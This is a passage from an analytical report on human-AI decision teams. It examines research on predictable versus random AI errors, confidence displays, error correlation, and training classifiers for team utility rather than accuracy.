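|---|---|---|
| Small circles | 100% | 0% |
| All small objects | 50% | 0% |
| Small red circles | 100% | 14% |
| Red circles | 50% | 17% |

A longer rule makes this more likely. Suppose Marvin fails on both small circles and red squares, and a player knows only about the small circles. Marvin is wrong about two of the six other kinds of object, the small and large red squares, so she sees errors in a third of the remaining cases. If she thinks these errors are random, she will stop looking for the second half of the rule.

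She may keep making this mistake because she can still earn a steady profit. In this example, Marvin is wrong about half of all objects. If the game instead kept Marvin's accuracy at 80% and divided the errors equally between small circles and red squares, Marvin would be wrong in only 10 of the 90 rounds without a small circle. By overriding Marvin on small circles and accepting its other answers, she would earn $1.60 in 100 rounds, half of what she could earn if she knew the full rule.

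A player can sometimes tell random errors from consistent ones by comparing objects that look identical. If Marvin is right about one small red square and wrong about another, no rule that uses only the visible features can explain both results. If she sees three features, she will have many chances to compare. If she sees six, most kinds of object will appear no more than twice in 100 rounds, so she may be unable to tell a complicated rule from random errors.

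### Four versions of Marvin

Marvin's errors were completely consistent in the experiments on rule length. To test the effect of randomness, Bansal and colleagues compared a consistent version with three others. In the two one-sided versions, Marvin was right about all the objects outside the region but wrong about 85% of those inside it in one version and 70% in the other. In the two-sided version, it was wrong about 85% of the objects inside the region and 15% of those outside.

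In the consistent version and both one-sided versions, the percentage of workers who chose the best action rose over the rounds and reached 100%. In the two-sided version, it stayed close to 50%. The researchers concluded that developers should make an AI's errors as predictable as they can.

One-sided errors are easier to learn from because they occur only inside the region where Marvin tends to fail, so every error gives reliable information. Suppose a player is trying to decide whether Marvin fails on all circles or only on small ones. A single error on a large circle rules out "small circles", even if Marvin gets 30% of the region right. A right answer on a large circle counts against "all circles", but less strongly than if Marvin always failed in the region, because it might be one of the 30%. Two-sided errors also occur outside the region, so neither result is conclusive.

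This would only moderately handicap a perfect reasoner who knew the probabilities. Whenever two possible rules disagreed about an object, the result would favour one of them by 0.85 to 0.15, or nearly 6 to 1. Two results that favoured the same rule would together favour it by about 32 to 1. But the players did not know the probabilities, and they had to remember results that contradicted each other. Many of the errors would also have misled them. If the region covered 20% of the objects, Marvin would have made about 29 errors in 100 rounds, 12 of them outside the region.

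### Other differences between the versions

The two-sided version also gave players less reason to learn. In the other versions, accepting Marvin's advice outside the region always earned 4 cents. In the two-sided version, it earned 4 cents 85% of the time and lost 16 cents the rest of the time, for an average gain of 1 cent. A player who gave up and always pressed Compute therefore missed out on much less money than in the other versions.

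She might even have pressed Compute out of caution. Someone who minds losing 16 cents more than she enjoys winning 4 cents four times could reasonably refuse a gamble that earns 1 cent on average. She would also have found it hard to discover that accepting was profitable on average, since an error rate of 15% is only just below the 20% at which the average profit falls to zero. After 80 objects from outside the region, there would still be about a one-in-seven chance that Marvin had been wrong about at least 20% of them.

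A result near 50% therefore doesn't prove that players failed to find the region. Players who had found it but distrusted Marvin everywhere would have described it correctly when asked, and players who had partly learned it would have pressed Compute more often inside it than outside. Either measure would be more informative about players' mental models than the percentage who chose the best action.

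The versions must also have differed in either Marvin's accuracy or the size of its error region. The next table shows both possibilities. The scores are averages over 100 rounds for a player who knows the region and always makes the better choice.

| Error rate inside/outside | Accuracy if the region covers 20% of objects | Best score | Size of the region if accuracy is 80% | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
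| 1/0 | 80% | $3.20 | 20% | $3.20 |
| 0.85/0 | 83% | $3.20 | 24% | $3.06 |
| 0.7/0 | 86% | $3.20 | 29% | $2.86 |
| 0.85/0.15 | 71% | $0.80 | 7% | $0.93 |

Bansal and colleagues do not specify which of the two they held constant. They probably fixed Marvin's accuracy when they varied the length of the rule, and their conclusion about equally accurate systems suggests that they did the same here. But they also write that the 0.7/0 version had "clearly more rounds where Marvin was correct" and fewer than half of the workers trusted it. This could mean that Marvin was right more often in that version, so its accuracy varied. It could also mean only that there were more rounds in which Marvin was right and most workers overrode it, which could happen even if its accuracy was fixed.

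If the region stayed the same size, the two-sided Marvin was the least accurate of the four by nine percentage points. In that case, players may have distrusted it because it was wrong more often, not because its errors were random. The one-sided versions would also have been more accurate than the consistent one, so any extra trouble players had with them would be stronger evidence that random errors do harm.

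If accuracy stayed the same, the two-sided region was so small that players would have met only about seven objects from it in 100 rounds, compared with 20 or more in the other versions. About 14 of Marvin's 20 errors would have been outside the region, so players would have had few examples to learn from and many distractions. On either reading, the lower reward for accepting applies, and the two-sided version differed from the others in more than its randomness.

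Bansal and colleagues present the rounds in which most workers wrongly overrode the 0.7/0 version as evidence that randomness makes it hard to trust Marvin and learn its errors, but workers who had learned its errors might have done the same. If Marvin is wrong about 70% of small circles, accepting its advice on one loses 10 cents on average. A player who understood this perfectly would override it on every small circle, including the 30% it had right, which would make up six to nine rounds out of 100. She would miss out on 4 cents in each of those rounds because the errors were random, even though her mental model was as good as it could be.

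It is also unclear what counted as the best action. If the researchers judged each choice by whether Marvin was right in that round, even a player who knew the two-sided region would have made the best choice only 85% of the time. That is still far above 50%, so this scoring method can't explain the whole result.

A fairer comparison would keep both Marvin's accuracy and the average payoffs the same for random and consistent errors. Suppose that the error region covers 20% of the objects, and that Marvin is wrong about 60% of those inside it and 10% of those outside. Marvin's accuracy is then 80%, the same as with fully consistent errors and a region of the same size. If the researchers also doubled the stakes, to a gain of 8 cents and a loss of 32, accepting would earn an average of 4 cents outside the region and lose an average of 16 cents inside it, just as it does with consistent errors.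 If players still did worse with random errors, the likely cause would be the randomness, either because it made the region harder to learn or because it made accepting feel riskier.

### Learning from imperfect explanations

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested people's tolerance for noise without changing what a right answer was worth. It is only indirect evidence about CAJA, because the noise was in the AI's explanations, not in its errors. In the experiment, 200 people predicted whether a simulated AI would put a wavy line in class A or class B. The answer depended on one short stretch of the line, where a peak meant A and a valley meant B. The rest of the line had random peaks and valleys of similar size, so participants needed a coloured overlay to show them which stretch mattered.

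The researchers varied how well the overlay matched the right stretch. It matched completely for one group, and for the others they shifted it sideways so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it was in the right place. Participants practised on 20 lines, learning the AI's answer after each one, and then predicted its answers for 20 more without feedback. Afterwards, they described the pattern they thought the AI used.

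| Overlay in the right place | Correct predictions in the test | Participants who described the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

During practice, only the group with fully correct overlays did clearly better on average than the 50% expected from guessing. But the test results suggest that people can also learn from imperfect explanations. The test scores of the 100% and 85% groups were close enough that the difference could be due to chance, and the 85% group described the right pattern at least as often. Both measures fell sharply between 85% and 70%, while the 70% and 55% groups had similar test scores.

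The averages also hide large differences between people. With fully correct overlays, some participants predicted the AI's answers very well and others did little better than guess. With overlays that were 70% or 55% correct, nobody got more than three quarters of the answers right. Baer and colleagues conclude that less accurate explanations reduced the number of people who could predict the AI well, rather than simply making everyone a little worse. The flat average in CAJA's two-sided version might similarly combine a few players who learned the region with many who never did.

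However, a shifted overlay not only made the rule harder to discover but also hid part of the stretch that mattered, so a participant who knew the rule could still have misread the line. Testing some people who had been told the rule would have shown how much of the drop came from the hidden stretch. CAJA's two-sided version has the same problem, because a player who knows the region still doesn't know which objects outside it Marvin will get wrong.

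### Steady reliability and complacency

Another concern, from research on how people supervise automated systems, is that people may stop paying attention to a machine that behaves predictably. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people use a flight simulator for four half-hour sessions. Participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated system looked for malfunctions, and the researchers measured how well participants noticed the malfunctions it missed. The system's reliability stayed constant, either high or low, for some participants and alternated between low and high every 10 minutes for others.

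After about 20 minutes, participants whose system had constant reliability were much worse at noticing its failures, but only when they had other work to do. When monitoring was their sole task, participants detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the reliability varied. Experience may not solve the problem. According to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, complacency affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice does not overcome it.

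CAJA was not a good test of complacency. Its players had only one task, had to press a button in every round and lost money soon after a mistake. In these respects, they were more like the participants who only monitored the system, while a doctor with a full ward is more like those who also had to fly the aircraft.

But steady reliability is different from consistent errors. Parasuraman and colleagues varied how often the automation failed over time, while Bansal and colleagues varied how well the visible features predicted a failure. An AI can be right about 80% of patients every month whether its errors are easy or impossible to anticipate. The flight experiment therefore doesn't justify making errors more random. Its constant-reliability condition included systems that failed often, so frequent failures alone did not keep people alert.

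Bagheri and Jamieson (2004), in *The impact of context-related reliability on automation failure detection and scanning behaviour*, studied automation whose reliability depends on the context. A person who can recognise the contexts in which the automation is likely to fail can save her attention for them.

A doctor with limited time can catch more of a classifier's errors if they are concentrated in a group of patients she can recognise. Suppose she can check 20 of every 100 recommendations, a careful check always reveals an error, and the classifier makes 20 errors. If all the errors concern a recognisable group of 20 patients, she can catch every one by checking that group. If the classifier is wrong about 60% of the group and 10% of the other patients, she catches 12. If the errors are spread evenly over all 100 patients, she catches about four, whichever patients she chooses.

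A doctor who has learned that the AI's recommendations for the other 80 patients are safe has good reason to stop checking them. If the hospital then replaces the classifier or begins to admit different patients, the error region may move, and she may miss the new errors. She could guard against this by checking a few of these recommendations at random, though that would leave her less time for the ones she knows are risky.

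## When a less accurate AI makes a better team

Developers often train several models for the same job and keep the most accurate one. If a person will be working with the AI, Bansal and colleagues recommend also comparing the models' errors. If two models are about equally accurate, the developer should choose the one with more consistent errors. If that model is slightly less accurate, the developer should estimate how many mistakes people would make because they couldn't predict the other model's errors, and weigh those mistakes against the difference in accuracy. The researchers expect that giving up a negligible amount of accuracy will often improve the team's results by more than the amount given up.

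The experiments on parsimony and stochasticity were not designed to compare a predictable AI with a more accurate but less predictable one. For the stochasticity results, Bansal divided players' scores with each version of Marvin, the game's AI, by the best possible score with that version. The results therefore show how much of the available money players earned, but not which version earned them the most.

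### What each AI would earn

The game's payoffs can still be used to estimate when the trade is worthwhile. In the worked examples below, *b* is the AI's accuracy, *s* is the share of its correct advice that the player accepts, and *q* is the share of its errors that she catches. If overriding is worth nothing, as in CAJA, her average score per round is:

*b* × *s* × gain − (1 − *b*) × (1 − *q*) × loss

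Suppose one AI is right 80% of the time and fails only on small circles, while another is right 90% of the time but its errors follow no pattern. A player who has learned exactly when the first AI fails earns 0.8 × 4, or 3.2 cents a round. With the second AI, her best option is to accept everything, which earns 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 16, or 2.0 cents. The second AI would need to be 96% accurate to match the first.

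This result depends on how much a mistake costs and how many errors the player catches. The next table assumes the player accepts all correct advice from the 80% accurate AI, and shows how accurate the unpredictable AI must be to tie with it.

| Loss from accepting a wrong answer | Player catches every error | Player catches half the errors |
|---|---|---|
| 4 cents (same as the gain) | 90% | 85% |
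| 8 cents | 93.3% | 86.7% |
| 16 cents (as in CAJA) | 96% | 88% |

With the game's payoffs, an AI that was right only half the time would earn the player as much as the 90% accurate one if she knew exactly which half. She would earn 4 cents on each round the AI got right and press Compute on the rest.

### How well and how quickly the player must learn

For an 80% accurate AI, the formula simplifies to 3.2 × (*s* + *q* − 1) cents. Rejecting a tenth of the correct advice costs as much as missing a tenth of the errors, because correct recommendations are four times as common as errors but wrongly rejecting one costs a quarter as much as wrongly accepting an error. To earn more than 2.0 cents a round, the player needs *s* + *q* to exceed 1.625. For example, if she accepts 90% of the correct advice, she must catch at least 73% of the errors.

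She also needs time to learn the predictable AI's error region. With the 90% accurate AI, she can accept every recommendation from the start and earn an average total of $2.00 over 100 rounds. If she earns nothing with the predictable AI until she has learned the region, and 3.2 cents a round afterwards, she must learn it within about 37 rounds to earn more than $2.00.

That assumption is pessimistic, because a player who has learned part of the region already earns something. If her average score rose steadily from zero to 3.2 cents, she could take up to 75 rounds to get there and still tie. The worker in the published log made most of her wrong decisions before round 45, which is between the two limits. Learning time matters less in a longer job. Over 1,000 rounds, the player could earn nothing for the first 375 and still tie.

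Bansal's plots roughly indicate whether real players learned enough. Always accepting the 90% accurate AI would earn $1.00 over the last 50 rounds. With a two-literal rule and three to six visible features, scores fell as the number of features rose, on a plotted scale of $0.70 to $1.40. If the scores filled most of that range, players who saw three features earned more than $1.00 and those who saw six earned less. The predictable AI might then be the better choice for the simpler task but not the harder one.

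### Counting only correct decisions

People outside the game don't have a button that always gives the right answer. Suppose that only accuracy matters and that the person is right in a share *h* of the cases where she overrides the AI. If she has learned exactly which cases the 80% accurate AI gets wrong, the team's accuracy is 0.8 + 0.2*h*, which is higher than 0.9 only if *h* is above one half.

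Less consistent errors make this much harder. In every 100 patients, the classifier in the earlier example misclassifies 60% of a group of 20 and 10% of the other 80, so it is also 80% accurate. If the person overrides it on the whole group of 20, the team's accuracy is 0.72 + 0.2*h*, so she needs to be right more than 90% of the time on that group to beat the more accurate AI.

If there are only two possible answers and the AI is always wrong inside the region, the person can choose the opposite answer. But a developer who knew the region could program the AI to do the same, or send those cases to a person. The trade therefore matters most when the developer can't do either, perhaps because only the person can see the features that mark the errors.

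An AI can also help people spot its errors by reporting how confident it is. In a different paper also titled *Beyond Accuracy*, Li and Steyvers (2025) model a person who follows the AI only when its confidence implies that it is more likely than the person to be right. They measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones with an AUC, which here is the chance that the AI is more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. If the separation is perfect and the AI is 80% accurate, their formula for the team's accuracy reduces to 0.8 + 0.2*h*, where *h* is the person's accuracy without the AI.

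Real confidence scores are less informative. For example, according to the formula, a person who is 70% accurate on her own would reach 89.6% with help from an AI that is 80% accurate and has an AUC of 0.95. That is just short of the 90% she would get by always following the more accurate AI. A person who is 80% accurate on her own would reach 92.1% with the same help. Li and Steyvers found that if the person does no better than chance, the more accurate AI always makes the better team, because she should just follow it. They also found that a less accurate AI gave better results in an experiment with people.

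Greenwood, Levy and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Algorithmic Delegates*, model people who hand some decisions to a machine without reviewing its answers. They prove that a team can do arbitrarily worse with the machine that is best on its own than with a less accurate one designed for the cases people will hand over.

In one example, the task is to estimate a number in each of 16 situations arranged in a grid. The person sees only the row and the machine sees only the column. In one row the right answer is always 40, so the person needs no help there, but including that row in the machine's training distorts its estimates for the other rows. Leaving that row out of training raises the machine's average squared error over the whole grid from 202 to about 268, but cuts the team's from 54.5 to 5.3.

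The example assumes the person already knows whether she or the machine does better in each row, which a CAJA player would have to learn.

### When the advantage disappears

A predictable but less accurate AI can lose its advantage for several reasons:

- Mistakes are cheap. If accepting a wrong answer cost nothing, the player could accept everything and would earn more with the more accurate AI.
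- People don't learn the error region, or an update moves it after they have learned it.
- Overriding is expensive. If each override cost the player 6 cents in time and effort, the predictable AI in the example would earn 2.0 cents a round, the same as the more accurate one.
- The person is often wrong when she overrides the AI.
- People can also anticipate the more accurate AI's errors. If they caught three quarters of them and still accepted all of its correct advice, they would earn 3.2 cents a round with either AI.
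- People can quickly check each recommendation.

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) illustrates the last condition with a maze. An AI predicts whether there is a route from the entrance to the exit, and highlights the route if it predicts one. A person can follow the highlighted line much faster than she could solve the maze, and she needs to solve it herself only if the line runs through a wall. Such a team can outperform both of its members even if the AI is less accurate than the person. However, a highlighted line that runs through a wall does not prove that there is no other route.

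The more accurate AI is usually the better choice when checking its recommendations is cheap. If a player could check every recommendation from the 90% accurate AI, she would earn 3.6 cents a round minus the cost of the check. That is more than the 3.2 cents she would earn with the predictable AI, as long as a check costs less than 0.4 cents, a tenth of what she gains from a correct answer.

Fok and Weld argue that most tasks don't allow such checks. They list 29 results from earlier studies of AI explanations, and judge that the explanations let people verify the answer in only five. In all five, the team did better than either the person or the AI alone. The other 24 showed no clear benefit of this kind. This pattern depends partly on Fok and Weld's own judgement of which explanations made verification possible.

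### Errors that people and AIs share

A person can't correct an AI's errors if she finds the same cases difficult. Researchers measure this overlap with the error correlation, which is positive if the person and the AI tend to be wrong on the same cases, and zero if the AI is wrong equally often on the cases she gets right and the cases she gets wrong.

Suppose a person and a predictable AI are each right 80% of the time on a task with many possible answers, so that knowing the AI is wrong does not reveal the right answer. The person knows exactly where the AI fails and answers those cases herself. If their errors are independent, she is right on about 80% of those cases, and the team is 96% accurate. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, she is right on only about 40% of them, and the team is 88% accurate, which is worse than an AI that is 90% accurate on its own. The team and the more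 accurate AI are equally accurate at a correlation of 0.375.

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, present a theorem about rules that combine two members' answers using each member's confidence. Under the theorem, no such rule can beat the more accurate member when the two members' errors are correlated above a certain level. A team can gain only when its members disagree. As the correlation rises, they disagree less often, and in more of their disagreements both are unsure, so their confidence gives little indication of who is right.

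The researchers tested this on 4,000 pairings of a person with an AI model, using images that people and models had sorted into 16 categories. Combining each pair's answers improved accuracy by 4.2% on average when the correlation was below the predicted threshold. The average gain above the threshold was 0.3%, which could have been due to chance.

Where the threshold lies is less certain. For two equally accurate members, the paper puts it at roughly their accuracy, and applies this formula to members who are 80% accurate. But according to a footnote, the formula holds only for members who do little better than guess. The proof outline also implies a higher threshold. Equally accurate members need only do better than a coin toss when they disagree, and their chances fall to that level only as the correlation approaches 1.

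The paper's limits on the gain have a similar problem. For some teams whose members' confidence scores differ greatly in quality, the formula guarantees a gain of 25 percentage points even if the better member is already 90% accurate, which is impossible. The general conclusion that shared errors reduce the benefit of teamwork is much better supported than these numbers.

The theorem also covers only rules that use the two answers and the two confidence levels. A CAJA player uses the object's features as well, so the theorem does not limit what she can gain from knowing that Marvin fails on small circles. It does not apply to discussions in which the members come up with a new answer, either.

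Combining predictions can make a team less accurate even when every member is well calibrated, meaning that when they are 90% sure, they are right 90% of the time. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves that any fixed rule for combining such predictions into a yes-or-no answer will sometimes do worse than the least accurate member, unless the rule essentially always follows the same member.

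For example, suppose a person and an AI answer the same 100 questions. Each is 90% sure of 50 answers, of which 45 are right, and 60% sure of the other 50, of which 30 are right, so each gets 75 right. They might give the same answer to 90 questions and get 70 of those right. On the other ten, the more confident one might always be wrong. A team that followed its more confident member would then get only 70 right.

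The theorem makes an exception for a member who is completely certain, since a well-calibrated member who is certain is always right. A person can have this certainty when there are only two possible answers, the AI's errors are perfectly consistent, and the person has fully learned where they occur. Otherwise, Peng and colleagues argue, a team needs to know how its members' errors relate to each other, which it can learn from past cases.

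People often have to use an AI before they know how good it is. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, ask when a person in this position can be sure of benefiting from the AI's predictions. If those predictions are at least somewhat informative and the AI's errors are negatively correlated with the person's, some way of combining their predictions is guaranteed to improve on the person's own. If the errors are positively correlated, improvement can be guaranteed only if the AI is informative enough, and the person's own predictions are poor enough, to outweigh the errors they share.

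They then measured the correlation for forecasts by people and by OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. It was 0.22 for forecasts of the results of 43 social science experiments and 0.96 for questions from ForecastBench, a forecasting test. The ForecastBench figure may be inflated. If those forecasts were probabilities, the people and the AI both had larger average errors than they would have had by answering "50%" every time, so a flaw common to both sets of forecasts could have produced much of the correlation.

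Byun and Wilder also tried prompts that asked the AI to disagree with the obvious view or look for factors people had missed. Only one of 12 combinations of prompt and task made the correlation negative. In that case, combining the AI's forecasts with people's reduced the average squared error by about 6% compared with the best use of the human forecasts alone.

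## Training an AI for the team's result

A developer who wants a better team can change what a model learns to do, as well as choose between finished models. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2021), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, tried this with classifiers that report their confidence in each recommendation. They assumed that a person accepts a recommendation if the confidence is high enough, and otherwise ignores it and solves the case herself.

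### When to accept

In their scheme, a correct decision earns 1 and a wrong one costs *β*. Solving a case also costs *λ* in time and effort, and the person is right in a share *a* of the cases she solves. If the AI's confidence *p* is the true probability that it is right, the average payoffs are:

- Accept: *p* − (1 − *p*)*β* = (1 + *β*)*p* − *β*
- Solve: (1 + *β*)*a* − *β* − *λ*

The two are equal when *p* = *c*, where *c* = *a* − *λ*/(1 + *β*), so she should accept if the AI's confidence is at least *c*. The threshold rises if she is more accurate or the penalty for mistakes is larger, and falls if solving takes more effort. In most of the experiments, the person is always right (*a* = 1), and the penalty is 0.5 for effort and 1 for a mistake. The threshold is then 0.75, and a person who solves every case herself earns 0.5 per case.

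The 80% threshold in CAJA fits the same formula, with *a* = 1 and *λ*/(1 + *β*) = 4/20.

Below the threshold, the AI's answers make no difference, because the person ignores them. Bansal and colleagues illustrate the consequence using a classifier that separates two kinds of case with a straight line. It is unsure about cases near the line. In one position, the line puts clusters A and B on the correct sides, but A is too close to it for the person to rely on the AI there. Moving the line away from A makes the AI confident about A but wrong about B.

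Suppose that A and B each contain 10% of the cases, and the AI is right and confident about all the others. With the first line, the person solves both clusters herself and the team averages 0.90. With the second, she solves only B and the team averages 0.95, even though the AI's accuracy falls from 100% to 90%. The second line helps only if the AI is unsure about B. If the AI were confidently wrong there, she would accept its answers and the average would fall to 0.80.

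### Putting the team into the loss function

Training adjusts a model to reduce a number called the loss. Classifiers commonly use log-loss, which is lower when the model gives a higher probability to the right answer. Log-loss counts every case, including those that a person would solve without the model's help.

Bansal and colleagues replaced log-loss with the negative of the team's expected utility. If the AI gives the right answer a probability of *q*, the expected utility is (1 + *β*)*q* − *β* when the person accepts the AI's recommendation, and (1 + *β*)*a* − *β* − *λ* when she solves the case herself. With the usual values, these are 2*q* − 1 and 0.5.

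The second score is the same whatever the AI answers, so small adjustments to the model don't change it. A classifier with random initial settings is unsure about most cases, so the researchers' classifiers at first failed to improve. The researchers solved this by first training each classifier for accuracy and then retraining it with the new loss.

The researchers tested the method on two synthetic datasets, Scenario1 and Moons, and four real ones. The real data covered German loan applicants, credit risk (from the company FICO), criminal reoffending, and hospital deaths (from the MIMIC database). They trained a linear classifier and a small neural network on each dataset. They then calculated what a person who always followed the threshold rule would have earned, without testing any human subjects.

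The paper reports two kinds of utility. Expected utility is the score used in training. Empirical utility uses the actual payoffs: 1 when the person accepts a right answer from the AI, −1 when they accept a wrong one and 0.5 when they solve the case themselves. The table shows the linear classifier before and after retraining.

| Dataset | AI accuracy | Expected utility | Empirical utility |
|---|---|---|---|
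| Scenario1 (synthetic) | 85.8% → 69.3% | 0.524 → 0.626 | 0.593 → 0.654 |
| Moons (synthetic) | 88.5% → 86.5% | 0.687 → 0.766 | 0.790 → 0.784 |
| German loans | 75.4% → 73.9% | 0.529 → 0.529 | 0.594 → 0.575 |
| Credit risk (FICO) | 72.9% → 48.2% | 0.487 → 0.500 | 0.575 → 0.500 |
| Reoffending | 66.9% → 49.9% | 0.485 → 0.500 | 0.520 → 0.500 |
| Hospital deaths (MIMIC) | 88.1% → 87.7% | 0.694 → 0.760 | 0.800 → 0.765 |

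This report uses 0.626 as the new expected utility for Scenario1, the value implied by the gain of 0.102 in the paper's results table. The paper's text gives 0.606.

Expected utility rose in 10 of 12 comparisons across both types of model. Empirical utility rose in only three, all with synthetic data, and fell for both types of model on the four real datasets.

The neural network's results on Scenario1 are the best evidence for the researchers' idea. When trained for accuracy, it got every case right, yet its empirical utility was 0.854. Since it made no errors, the shortfall must have come from cases where it was right but its confidence was too low for the person to accept its answer, which would be about 29% of the total. Retraining reduced its accuracy to 90% but raised its empirical utility to 0.911.

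### Gains from an AI that nobody uses

The credit-risk and reoffending classifiers both ended with a utility of 0.500, the same as when a person solves every case alone. Bansal and colleagues write that the credit-risk classifier "learned to always be uncertain". All of the gain in expected utility on these datasets therefore appears to come from people no longer relying on the AI.

The researchers suggest that such an AI may not be worth deploying, because its expected utility was below 0.5 before retraining. But its empirical utility was 0.575 for credit risk and 0.520 for reoffending, so a person who followed the threshold rule would have done better with it than alone, and retraining removed that benefit.

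The two measures disagree partly because the training score penalises the AI's uncertainty twice, once because some answers are wrong and again because the AI gave the right ones a probability below 1. Suppose the AI is 80% confident in some answers and is right on about 80% of them. Accepting them actually earns an average of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.60, which is better than solving. The training score is 0.6 for each right answer and −0.6 for each wrong one, which averages only 0.36.

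If the AI's confidence is accurate, the training score therefore favours solving until the confidence reaches about 85%, although accepting is better from 75%. Retraining can raise the score by making the AI report too little confidence to be used, or by making it overstate its confidence. If the AI reported 100% confidence in the same answers, its average score would be 0.60. The researchers write that expected utility rewards calibrated confidence, but here it rewards confidence that is too low or too high.

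They checked whether the disagreement arose because training had stopped at a poor solution. They reduced each real dataset to its two most informative features and searched exhaustively for the linear classifier with the highest expected utility. Empirical utility still fell on all four real datasets. When they searched for the highest empirical utility instead, it rose by 0.005 for hospital deaths and 0.007 for reoffending, and fell slightly on the two credit datasets when they tested the classifiers on new cases. Giving up accuracy brought little gain for these simple classifiers.

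The AI can help more when people make mistakes. If a person is right 80% of the time, solving every case herself gives her an expected utility of only 0.1. In this setting, expected utility with the credit-risk classifier rose from 0.257 to 0.390, so people were still using its advice. The researchers don't report empirical utility for this test, so actual utility may have risen less or fallen.

### Confidence instead of a mental model

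In CAJA, Marvin is predictable if its errors follow a rule the player can see, whereas the AI in the 2021 paper is predictable if it is nearly always right when it is confident. Even if that AI's errors followed a very complicated pattern, the person would need to know only one number, the confidence threshold.

People might not need to learn where an AI fails (its error region) if it can display accurate confidence. This works only if the confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, people interpret it correctly, and the confidence accounts for what they know themselves.

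The first condition often fails. An AI that is right 80% of the time and reports 80% confidence for every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help people choose which answers to override. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's confidence was distributed similarly across its right and wrong answers. Using confidence to choose between the AI's answer and a person's gave 69.3% accuracy, compared with 68.9% for the AI alone. There was also little to gain, because the AI was wrong and people were right on only 8.9% of the questions.

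People also have to learn what a confidence score means. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 people judged whether an AI had correctly identified the more common colour in a cloud of moving dots. The two colours were equally common, so participants could rely only on the AI's stated confidence. After each of 50 rounds, they found out whether the AI had been "right", which it was half the time.

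| How the AI reported its confidence | Correct judgements, rounds 1–10 | Correct judgements, rounds 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (lower when right) | 42% | 69% |

People adjusted well to an AI that consistently overstated or understated its confidence. But when lower confidence meant a better answer, 44% of participants failed to learn the pattern, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups.

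These results favour confidence scores, because the scores separated right answers from wrong ones so well that a perfect observer could have judged 97% of cases correctly, and because participants got immediate feedback. However, even the standard scores were not calibrated. The formula that generated them implies that answers shown with 60% confidence were right about 96% of the time, so participants had to learn more than they would have with an accurate display.

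However, accurate probabilities may not change what people do. In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) showed 150 people rain forecasts and 175 others predictions of whether borrowers would repay a loan. Calibrating the AI hardly changed how closely people's decisions followed its predictions. The researchers then adjusted the probabilities for the way people tend to perceive them. For example, if people treat a stated 90% as 80%, the display should show 90% when the true chance is 80%. With this adjustment, decisions followed the calibrated predictions more closely. The study measured how closely people followed the AI, not how often they were right to follow it.

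The hardest problem for the objection is that a confidence score can leave out information that only the person has. Suppose a classifier reports 80% confidence for every patient in two equally large groups. It is right about all the patients who take their tablets and 60% of those who don't, so its confidence is perfectly calibrated for the two groups together. If the record doesn't show who takes their tablets, only the doctor can tell the groups apart, and she still has to learn that the classifier is wrong more often about patients who don't take them.

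Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, studied a related problem with 703 people. Participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn from the pile was red or black. They then saw the AI's confidence that it was red and could change their guess. Three groups had the same perfectly calibrated AI, but the researchers varied how well its confidence aligned with the participants' own. The two are aligned if red is never less likely when both the person and the AI are more confident in it.

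The researchers reduced alignment in one group by showing participants too few red cards when the pile had more red than the AI's confidence implied, and too many when it had less. Among participants whose first guess was not the best one, those in the two better-aligned groups were at least 15 percentage points more likely to end up with the best guess. The groups saw different samples of cards, so alignment may not explain the whole difference. In a fourth group, the researchers adjusted the AI's confidence to fit how people's confidence varied, and this improved results by only about two points.

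*Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) proves that alignment can also make it easier to learn when to trust the AI in yes-or-no decisions. Suppose a person has four levels of confidence in her own judgement and the AI reports ten. In general, she may have to learn the best decision for each of the 40 combinations. With perfect alignment, she only has to learn four thresholds for the AI's confidence, one for each level of her own.

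Let *H* be the number of her confidence levels, *B* the number of the AI's and *T* the number of decisions. In the worst case, any learning method's total regret grows at least as fast as √(*HBT*). With perfect alignment, a simple method keeps total regret to the order of √(*HT* log *T*), which does not depend on *B*. The proof assumes that she can always work out afterwards what each choice would have earned. The researchers tested the method by running it on data from two earlier studies, so they have not shown that people learn this way.

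Displayed confidence can therefore replace a mental model when it separates right answers from wrong ones and the person has no useful information of her own. Otherwise, she still has to learn when the AI's confidence is misleading. Seeing the AI's confidence may also affect how confident she is in her own answers. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) describes an experiment in which people's confidence in their own answers moved toward the AI's. For most of those affected, their confidence became a worse guide to their accuracy.

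### Training for how people behave

The 2021 paper assumed a perfectly rational person, and later researchers have used more realistic models of people. In *Designing Behavior-Aware AI to Improve the Human-AI Team Performance*, Mahmood, Lu and Yin (2024) assumed that people take an AI's advice when they are unsure of their own answer. Their method weights each training case by 1 minus people's confidence in their own answer, so that training concentrates on the cases where people need help.

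They tested it on photographs of five kinds of object, such as golf balls and parachutes, and five breeds of dog. In a pilot study, 206 people labelled 500 of the images, and the researchers estimated people's confidence on each image from how much the labels agreed. They then trained a standard AI and a weighted one, and 130 people classified images with help from one of the two.

| Images | Standard AI alone | Weighted AI alone | Team with standard AI | Team with weighted AI |
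|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 86% | 63% | 82% | 86% |
| Dogs | 61% | 71% | 55% | 64% |
| All | 73% | 67% | 68% | 75% |

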